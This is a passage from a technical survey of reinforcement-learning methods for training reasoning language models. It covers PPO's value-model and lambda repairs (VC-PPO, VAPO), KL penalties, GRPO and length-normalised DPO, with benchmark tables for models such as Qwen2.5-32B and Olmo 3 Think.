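Suppose an output has 1,000 tokens, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The copied model's predictions rise steadily from −3 at the first token to 1 at the last, or about 0.004 per token. With λ = 0.95, an early token's advantage is roughly the sum of the next 20 rises, or 0.08, whether the answer is right or wrong. The last token's advantage is 0 if the answer is right and −2 if it is wrong. Early tokens therefore get higher advantages than late ones in every output. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their runs, with a larger upward bias the earlier a token came. They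 attribute the shrinking outputs to this bias, because it makes training favour what the policy writes early over what it writes late.

They fix this with value pretraining. The developer generates outputs from the frozen starting policy and trains the value model to predict each output's reward. Reinforcement learning begins only once the predictions stop improving. With this change, they no longer saw output length collapse.

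The value model's error fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the model learned the range of the rewards in the fast phase and which tokens make success more likely in the slow phase. To see how much pretraining was needed, they tested policies on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with 30 problems a year. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy solved 20.6% of problems when the value model had been pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% for 100 steps and 25.1% for 150. They suspect that the value model overfits after 100 steps of pretraining. But the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in 32 attempts was the same for 100 and 150 steps, about 63%, so the evidence for overfitting is weak.

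### How far the final reward reaches

The second fault is setting λ to 0.95. The final reward then has a weight of 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end, and about 5 × 10⁻²³ when the token is 1,000 places before the end.

The decay harms the value model as well as the policy. The value model's targets are computed from the advantages, so early in a long trace a target amounts to a weighted average of the model's own predictions for later tokens. If those predictions are wrong, training reinforces the error. With λ = 1, the target at every token is the reward the output received.

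Yuan and colleagues therefore use λ = 1 for the value model and a lower λ for the policy, which they call decoupled GAE. They reason that the value model can average out noisy targets over many outputs, while noisy advantages do more damage to the policy. They also argue that using two values of λ adds no bias to the policy's update, but this is strictly true only when the policy's λ is 1. When it is lower, the advantages include the value model's predictions for later tokens, and errors in those predictions bias the update, as Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) point out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*.

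### VC-PPO's results

The two repairs together make up Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Yuan and colleagues tested it on the open model Qwen2.5-32B. They first fine-tuned the model on a few dozen examples showing how to separate reasoning from the answer, then trained it mostly on past AIME problems and other hard mathematics. The table gives percentages. It includes GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Codeforces (programming contests) to check performance on other subjects.

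| Context length | Method | AIME | AIME, at least once in 32 attempts | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | Plain PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| 8,000 tokens | GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 | – | – |
| 8,000 tokens | VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| 16,000 tokens | GRPO | 38.9 | 70.0 | 49.4 | 12.6 |
| 16,000 tokens | VC-PPO | 48.8 | 73.3 | 48.8 | 12.8 |

The paper's headline claim that the repairs raised PPO "from 5.6 to 49.0" compares a score at 8,000 tokens with one at 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, the score rose from 5.6 to 41.9, mostly because the original run had collapsed. GRPO, which has no value model, is a stronger baseline. VC-PPO beat it on AIME by 6 points at 8,000 tokens and 10 points at 16,000, but the two methods scored about the same on science and programming.

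With the value model's λ fixed at 1, the researchers also varied the policy's λ at the shorter length:

| Test | λ = 0.90 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, at least once in 32 attempts | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

They recommend a value from 0.95 to just below 1. The good result at 0.95 is surprising, because at this setting the final reward has almost no direct influence on tokens more than about 100 places from the end. For those tokens, the policy must have learned from changes in the value model's predictions. This suggests that the pretrained value model's predictions tracked, at least roughly, how well a trace was going.

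The paper gives less evidence about the value model's own λ. It reports a score of 29.4 on AIME for a version of VC-PPO "without decoupled GAE". Three of that version's four scores are identical to those in the λ = 1.00 column above, so it probably used λ = 1 for both models. If so, the result confirms that the policy does better with λ below 1, but doesn't show what happens when the value model's λ stays at 0.95.

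### A λ that depends on length

A follow-up from the same company fills that gap. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and added five more changes to PPO. The most relevant one here sets the policy's λ separately for each output. A single batch can contain very short and very long outputs, and a fixed λ can't suit them all. *VAPO* uses

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where l is the output's length in tokens and α is a constant, which the researchers set to 0.05. A token's advantage then mainly reflects the next αl tokens, or 5% of the output, however long it is.

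| Output length | λ | Tokens that mainly count | Final reward's weight, 100 tokens before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 400 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 50 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 | 82% |
| 30,000 | 0.9993 | 1,500 | 94% |

The formula gives the usual 0.95 for an output of 400 tokens. For longer outputs, the final reward reaches further back but still has almost no weight at the beginning. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) shows that its weight at the first token of a long output is about e^(−1/α), regardless of length. With α = 0.05, that is about two billionths. *VAPO*'s policy therefore still relies on the value model for most of the trace.

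The researchers removed each of the seven changes in turn and measured the average score on the 2024 AIME over 32 attempts:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λs | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the wider clip range | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for all tokens | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct outputs | 54 |
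| VAPO without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The three largest drops all come from the changes to the value model and λ. Without value pretraining, the model collapsed much as it did under plain PPO, where it ended up answering without any reasoning. All the drops together add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain over plain PPO, so the changes depend on one another and the table doesn't show what any of them would achieve alone.

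Two other changes also concern long outputs. The older code averaged the loss within each output before averaging over the batch, so a token in a 10,000-token trace counted a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token trace. *VAPO* weights every token equally. It also raises the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 while keeping the lower one at 0.8, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more.

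Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. DAPO, a method related to GRPO, scored 50 with the same base model. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reports the same ranking on a larger model with 150 billion parameters, where VAPO scored 79% and DAPO 73% in short runs.

### When λ = 1 works for the policy too

Other researchers got good results by setting λ to 1 for both models. DeepSeek-AI compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1.

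This does not necessarily contradict VC-PPO, whose policy did worst at λ = 1. DeepSeek-AI's report mentions only one λ, and ordinary PPO uses a single λ to compute both the policy's advantages and the value model's targets. Raising it would therefore have repaired the targets while making the advantages noisier, and the better targets could easily have helped more than the noise hurt. Yuan and colleagues had already repaired the targets, so raising the policy's λ only added noise. DeepSeek-AI also gives results for just two values, neither of them between 0.95 and 1, where VC-PPO did best.

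The strongest case for keeping PPO simple is *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), from StepFun and Tsinghua University. Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with plain PPO, using λ = 1 throughout and no KL penalty. Their value model began as a copy of the base language model with a random output layer. Because it had never learned to score finished text, it had no initial bias against unfinished text. The policy scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME with a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek-AI's GRPO-trained version of the same model, which scored 47.0%. When Hu and colleagues tried λ = 0.95, the reward rose slowly and unevenly and output length became unstable.

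Plain PPO can therefore match VC-PPO's 48.8% if the developer avoids the two faults from the start, although the two were trained on different data. One likely reason is that each update used many outputs. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 outputs for each of 128 prompts and used all 8,192 in a single policy update, while *VAPO* used 512 per update. Averaging over that many outputs removes much of the noise that comes with λ = 1, so there is little reason to accept the bias of a lower λ.

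Wei and colleagues tested this trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They trained the value model with λ = 1 and used *VAPO*'s formula for the policy, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, which gives the final reward a weight of about 0.005%, 14% or 51% at the first token. On mathematics with outputs of up to 4,096 tokens, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2 to 3 points when each update used only 4 or 16 outputs. With 1,024 or more outputs per update, PPO with α = 0.1 fell behind GRPO, while the versions that relied less on the value model matched it.

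The value model remained useful at larger batch sizes on a longer task, in which agents learned to run commands on a computer with up to 65,536 tokens of context. PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 outputs per update, and the two tied at 2,048. This part of the study had only one training run per setting. Even so, the results suggest choosing the policy's λ together with the batch size, well below 1 if generating many outputs per update is impractical and close to 1 otherwise.

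### A KL penalty that grows with length

Because the KL penalty adds up over every token, it can outweigh the reward on a long trace. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 and an average KL divergence of 0.05 per token, the penalty is 0.3 points for a 300-token reply and 20 points for a 20,000-token trace. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, shortening the trace by 1,000 tokens can raise the total reward as much as getting the answer right.

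DeepSeek-AI says it prefers GRPO partly because the KL penalty in PPO accumulates over the tokens, which may implicitly punish length and stop outputs from growing. GRPO adds the KL term to the loss instead of to each token's reward. Raising λ from 0.95 to 1 in PPO can make the problem worse. With λ = 0.95, a token's advantage mainly includes the penalties on the next 20 tokens or so, but with λ = 1 it includes the penalties on all later tokens. The value model learns to expect an average total penalty, so the penalty lowers advantages most for outputs that run longer than expected.

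The simplest fix is to set the penalty's coefficient to zero, as Yuan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues did. Hu and colleagues also tested the penalty separately in the reward and in the loss on a model with 7 billion parameters. Each version slowed training, limited the growth in length and lowered the average score on three benchmarks. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to keep a reference model in memory.

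DeepSeek-AI kept a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. In the example above, this would reduce the penalty on a 20,000-token trace from 20 points to 1. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which would have reset the divergence to zero about 25 times over DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. The company reasoned that a policy may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and a fixed reference model would increasingly hold it back.

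When the reference model is reset every 400 steps, the penalty limits how far the policy can move between resets, but not how far it can move in total, as it would with a fixed reference model. Nothing then keeps the policy close to the model that supervised fine-tuning produced.

### Value models that are too flat

By 2026, most developers had stopped using value models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods without one as the default for language models, partly because a value model is usually as large as the policy and doubles the memory needed. DeepSeek-AI also doubts that a value model can predict the final reward partway through a long trace, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. Researchers who kept the value model have since found further problems with it, including one caused by the repair to λ.

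Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared a value model's predictions with the policy's real chances of success. They stopped an output at 19 points, had the policy finish it at least 128 times from each, and counted how often the answer was correct. The success rate often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, but the value model's predictions hardly changed. The researchers call this value flattening.

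They trace it partly to the λ = 1 target, which is the same number at every token of an output. For an output with T tokens, predictions v₁ to v_T, an average prediction of v̄ and a reward of R, the value model's loss splits into two parts:

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)²

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the output, so the loss penalises any change from one token to the next. For the four-token output from the explanation of GAE, with predictions of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and a reward of 1, the loss is 0.175, of which 0.16 comes from the average being too low and 0.015 from the variation. The value model would still learn the true success rates given enough outputs that share the same beginning but end differently, but most long beginnings appear only once in training. Neighbouring tokens also share nearly all of their preceding text, so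 training on each one repeats almost the same update thousands of times.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the value model at only three points in each output, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for outputs of 6,144 tokens or more. The value model still makes predictions at every token. These are the average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with sparse value training |
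|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |

The gain was much smaller for the larger model. With three points chosen at random, the smaller model scored only 36.6, slightly below ordinary PPO. Removing the extra point near the end of long outputs lowered the smaller model's score by 1.5 and made its outputs much more repetitive.

To find the causes of instability, Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 problems it could already solve. Any sound method should raise the reward to nearly 100% on this test, but with plain PPO and λ = 1, the reward rose and then collapsed. The cause was PPO's clipping, which limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. A probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one of 50% can rise to 60%. Training became stable when the researchers limited the absolute change in probability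 instead. Clipping also helps to explain why Hu and colleagues had no such trouble with plain PPO. They updated the policy only once per batch, so clipping never applied, whereas Qi and colleagues made four updates.

Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again. Qi and colleagues traced this to the value model, whose predictions fell outside the possible range of rewards, 0 to 1, so they added a function to keep the predictions within that range. They also found that a common check on value models can be misleading. With λ below 1, the value model seemed to predict its targets almost perfectly, but only because the targets included its own earlier predictions. Computing the targets with λ = 1, as VC-PPO does, made the check meaningful and training more stable.

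After those repairs, they compared three settings of λ for the policy. A fixed λ of 0.99 learned the training problems fastest, but its score on the 2025 AIME fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, the score did not fall, but learning was slower. The best compromise was *VAPO*'s formula with α = 0.4, which gives the final reward a weight of about 8% at the first token. This α is eight times *VAPO*'s own, so the formula has carried over better than any one value of α.

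Two other papers change how the value model learns. *EasyPPO* (2026) attributes some of the instability to outputs that exceed the length limit and to rewards that are noisier in some cases than in others. It excludes the overlong outputs from the policy update but still trains the value model on them. *Start Classifying* (2026) treats value prediction as classification instead of fitting a single number.

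### Using the repairs with preference rewards

VC-PPO, *VAPO*, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and DeepSeek-AI's comparison all used tasks whose answers a program could check. None of them tested PPO on long traces with a reward model trained on preferences, so judging how well each repair would work in that setting requires some inference.

Value pretraining should also work well for preference-based training. It corrects a problem caused by initializing the value model as a copy of a reward model, and developers who train on preferences always have a reward model to copy. If that reward model reads only final answers, as DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model did, the copy would be an even worse starting point, because it would have to make predictions from reasoning traces, which were not in its training data. Value pretraining works with any source of reward, but here the reward model has to score all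 the extra outputs that pretraining requires.

The case for λ = 1 in the value model also applies to any source of reward, since the source doesn't change how fast the final reward fades. The best λ for the policy is less certain, because a reward model's graded scores contain errors, and the experiments on correctness don't measure how much noise those errors add. Qi and colleagues' limit on predictions requires a known range of rewards. Rubric scores have one, and they report that their method also improved training with rubric rewards. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no fixed range, so a developer would have to impose one.

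Removing the KL penalty is the hardest change to carry over to preference-based training. Yuan and colleagues set the coefficient to zero, arguing that a policy can't exploit a rule-based check the way it can exploit a reward model. That argument doesn't apply to preference rewards, and the penalty is one of the main protections against reward hacking. A smaller coefficient penalizes long outputs less but also weakens the protection on short ones. Resetting the reference model lets the policy drift gradually from its starting point. DeepSeek-AI's preference training lasted only 400 steps, which limited how far the policy could move regardless of the penalty.

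The closest thing to a full test of these repairs is the training of ByteDance's own reasoning model. *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that the company used value pretraining, separate λs and the length-dependent formula in a run that mixed checkable problems with requests such as creative writing and translation. For those requests, a reward model trained on human preferences compared two outputs, and its probability of answering "yes" served as the reward. Human evaluators preferred the finished model to DeepSeek-R1 on such tasks by a margin of 8%. The run shows that the repairs can work alongside preference rewards in a large model. But ByteDance didn't repeat the run without the repairs, and the two models differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much the repairs contributed.

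## Training without a value model or without a reward model

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replaces PPO's value model with a comparison among several outputs for the same prompt. DPO (direct preference optimisation) drops the reward model as well and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Both avoid some of PPO's difficulties with long traces, but each has its own.

### How GRPO works

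DeepSeek-AI introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of outputs, and a checker, judge or reward model scores each one. The software then calculates how far each score is from the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of output i, A_i is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. The mean replaces the value model's estimate of how well the policy usually does, but it is a single estimate for the whole output instead of one per token.

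Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem four times and a checker gives the answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes every token in the two correct answers more probable and every token in the two wrong ones less probable.

The rest resembles PPO. GRPO maximises the average, over the outputs in a group, of

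(1/T_i) × sum over tokens of [ min(ρ_t A_i, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β KL_t ]

T_i is the number of tokens in output i, and ρ_t is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, as in PPO. KL_t measures the divergence from the reference model at that token. Because the KL term is in the loss, a token is not penalised for the divergence of later tokens. In the simplest case, where the policy has not changed since it wrote the outputs, the total push on a token is

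A_i + β(π_ref/π − 1)

If the policy gives a token a probability of 30% and the reference model gives it 10%, the second term is −0.67β. With DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001, the term is about −0.00067, which is tiny compared with an advantage of 1, regardless of the trace's length.

GRPO calculates advantages only by comparing outputs within a group, so developers usually sample many more outputs per prompt than they would with PPO, as Lambert points out. If all the outputs are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update except the KL term.

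### Reward model scores in GRPO

If a reward model scores four replies to the nervous speaker at 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. The best reply gets a larger advantage than a correct answer did in the mathematics example. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.2 gap between the best and worst replies means there is only a 55% chance that a person would prefer the best one. The gap could easily be an error in the reward model, yet GRPO weights the two replies like a full success and a full failure.

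*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that when one output in a group scores higher than the rest, and the rest score equally, the size of the difference doesn't affect the advantages. In a group of eight, the top output gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether it is the only correct answer or scores just slightly higher. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when a prompt's reward variance falls to a quarter of its previous value and the noise stays the same, the minimum error in the prompt's update becomes four times as large.

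Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards emphasises differences within the group. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, argues that this emphasis keeps the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse. When a checker assigns the rewards, a difference between 0 and 1 usually reflects a real difference in correctness. Even then, the division changes how much each prompt counts. If one of 16 outputs is correct, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct output when half are correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update for a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. Without the division it would be proportional to the variance, so the prompt with one correct output would count about 23% as much as the evenly split one, instead of 48%.

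The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. The advantages in the example become +0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, which are small enough for clearer comparisons to outweigh them. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch has a similar effect. Filtering out groups with identical scores, a common step in training with checkers, would help little because a reward model rarely gives two outputs exactly the same score.

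In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left out the division because it amplifies noise in graded rewards. Their results suggest that the noise could become a bigger problem as training continues. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary GRPO on 10,000 chat prompts, using a reward model to score eight outputs per prompt. The model's length-adjusted win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, but the number of distinct answers on a test of variety fell from 5.28 to 2.08. As the outputs in a group become more alike, real differences in quality shrink and the reward model's errors account for more of the differences in score.

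The proposed method multiplies each output's reward by the share of the other outputs that differ from it in meaning. The win rate rose to 55.2% and the number of distinct answers to 5.49. Because this version also left out the division, the gains may not be due entirely to the new reward.

### One advantage for a whole trace

Suppose a policy reasons correctly for 6,000 tokens, makes an arithmetic error, and generates another 4,000 tokens before reaching a wrong answer. With GRPO, all 10,000 tokens get the same negative advantage, so the update discourages the correct reasoning as much as the error. With PPO, an accurate value model would lower its prediction at the error, which could concentrate the negative advantage there.

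Averaging should cancel most of this error, as with useless digressions in successful traces, but that takes many outputs, especially when the traces are long and rarely share more than a few opening sentences. No simple rule about position would fix the problem either. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) located the first mistake by hand in 100 traces with wrong answers, and its position varied widely.

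In practice, removing the value model may reduce performance only slightly if the developer samples enough outputs. DeepSeek-AI found that well-tuned PPO came close to GRPO on mathematics but didn't match it, and Wei and colleagues found that PPO's lead depended on small batches. Preference training probably needs larger batches than training on mathematics, because averaging has to remove the reward model's errors as well as the misplaced credit.

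### How DPO works

DPO avoids the question of how to score new outputs by never generating any during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as RLHF with PPO, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward function r, this formula gives the best possible policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

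The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each output y and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute that sum in practice, because there are far too many possible outputs. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

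Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. Replacing the best policy with the one in training gives DPO's loss:

m = β [ ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ]

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) )

Here y_w is the preferred output, y_l is the rejected one, and m is the margin between them. This is the usual loss for a reward model, with β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities in place of the score.

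Before training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so the margin m for any pair is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Training on the nervous speaker's pair raises the probability of the warm reply relative to the brisk one. A weight of 1 / (1 + exp(m)) scales the gradient, starting at 0.5 and shrinking as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

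DPO needs only two models, the policy and the reference model, and it uses outputs generated before training began. Not having to generate outputs during training is a large saving for reasoning models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think used 20 machines to generate outputs and 8 to update the policy, and the updating machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for outputs.

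In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, all with short outputs. With a fixed dataset, nothing scores the new kinds of output that the policy starts to produce as it changes. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using pairs generated by the reference model. If the pairs come from elsewhere, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred outputs to reduce its mismatch with the data.

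### What length does to DPO

The log-ratio of a whole output is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so DPO's margin grows with length. Suppose β is 0.1 and the average log-ratio per token is 0.01 higher in the preferred output than in the rejected one, which is about a 1% change in each token's probability. If both outputs have 300 tokens, the margin is 0.3 and the gradient weight is 0.43. If both have 10,000 tokens, the margin is 10 and the weight is about 0.00005. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, although the policy's probability for each token has barely changed.

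Unequal lengths cause a second problem. Suppose training has raised the average log-ratio to 0.01 per token in both outputs, but the preferred output has 10,000 tokens and the rejected one 6,000. The margin is 0.1 × (100 − 60), or 4, even though the average log-ratio per token is the same for both. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes this as a reward gap that partly reflects length rather than quality.

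Length normalisation divides each output's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

m = β [ (1/T_w) ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − (1/T_l) ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ]

T_w and T_l are the two lengths. Because an average is much smaller than a sum, developers use a larger β. Here are the gradient weights for the same gap of 0.01 per token:

| Tokens in each output | Plain DPO, β = 0.1 | Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 |
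|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.49 |

Both Olmo 3 Think models used the length-normalised loss with β = 5, and so did *Limite 1B* a year later. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) reports that length normalisation shortens responses and makes training more stable and results less sensitive to the settings.

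Normalisation also weakens the tie to the reference model on long outputs. For two outputs of equal length, a normalised β of 5 is the same as a plain β of 0.1 at 50 tokens and 0.0005 at 10,000. Developers make the same compromise when they lower PPO's KL coefficient for long traces. Ettinger and colleagues limited the policy's movement in other ways, by using learning rates of 7 or 8 × 10⁻⁸, about a fortieth of the rate Huang and colleagues used for PPO, and by making only one pass through the data. They found that performance rose up to a point and then fell, so they tuned the size of the dataset as well as the learning rate.

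Even normalised DPO applies the same weight to every token in an output, so it can't target the step where a mistake occurs. Xiong and colleagues therefore apply DPO to single steps. They take two candidate next steps after the same partial trace and estimate each one's chance of leading to a correct answer from eight attempts to finish the trace. They keep the pair only if one step's estimated chance is at least about 1.5 times the other's. Their system did better than reinforcement learning on final answers, but it also divided the work between a planner and an executor, so the gain doesn't come from step-level pairs alone. For an open-ended request, a reward model would have to score every completed attempt.

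### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

DPO needs pairs of outputs, but nobody has to compare the two outputs in each pair. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two outputs even when neither is better than what it already writes. Training the policy to imitate the better output would not help it and might harm it, but training it to prefer that output to the worse one can still push it toward better outputs.

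The first test used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training with the pairs reversed lowered the average to 1.1, and training with three headings in both responses left it at about 6.

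The policy learned to write more headings but did not learn that the target was three. Training could amplify an unwanted difference between preferred and rejected outputs, such as length or tone, in the same way.

The effect on general ability was much smaller in a controlled test. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The larger model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own responses instead lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2.

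A larger experiment gave stronger support. The researchers started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They used responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 57.5, as the preferred outputs and those from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data instead raised it to 63.0. The developers of that data had used much larger models to write the responses and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements to rank them.

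The larger model was assumed to have written the better response in every pair, and GPT-4o's judgments matched this assumption in 80.5% of them. Geng and colleagues also made 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap widened to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. However, pairing the largest model (72 billion parameters) with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse. In those runs, DPO lowered the probability of both outputs, and the researchers suspect that this discouraged good behaviour when both outputs were much better than the policy's own.

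They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. If one weak teacher is more accurate than another, the difference between them points towards the truth on average, even when both are worse than the student. With many dimensions, the teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the student's, so training on the difference usually helps. Training for too long makes the student learn the teachers' errors too, which fits the rise and fall that Ettinger and colleagues saw.

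### Olmo 3 Think

Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the model's data, code and intermediate versions. It is a useful test of DPO on long traces because Ettinger and colleagues measured the model after supervised fine-tuning, then after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning.

For DPO, Qwen3 32B generated the preferred outputs and Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones, both with reasoning traces. No person or judge compared the outputs. The 7B model trained on 150,000 pairs with a maximum length of about 16,000 tokens, and the 32B model trained on 200,000 pairs with a maximum length of about 8,000 tokens. In the last stage, both could generate up to about 32,000 tokens.

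That last stage used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation or applying a KL penalty. The researchers call it RLVR, but about a fifth of the prompts were general chat, for which a language model scored each response from 0 to 1. The table shows the results. The last column is Olmo 3.1, which continued the same run from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RLVR | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RLVR | 32B: longer RLVR |
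|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 88.6 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
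| AGI Eval (exams) | 77.2 | 79.1 | 81.5 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| HumanEvalPlus (code) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
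| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

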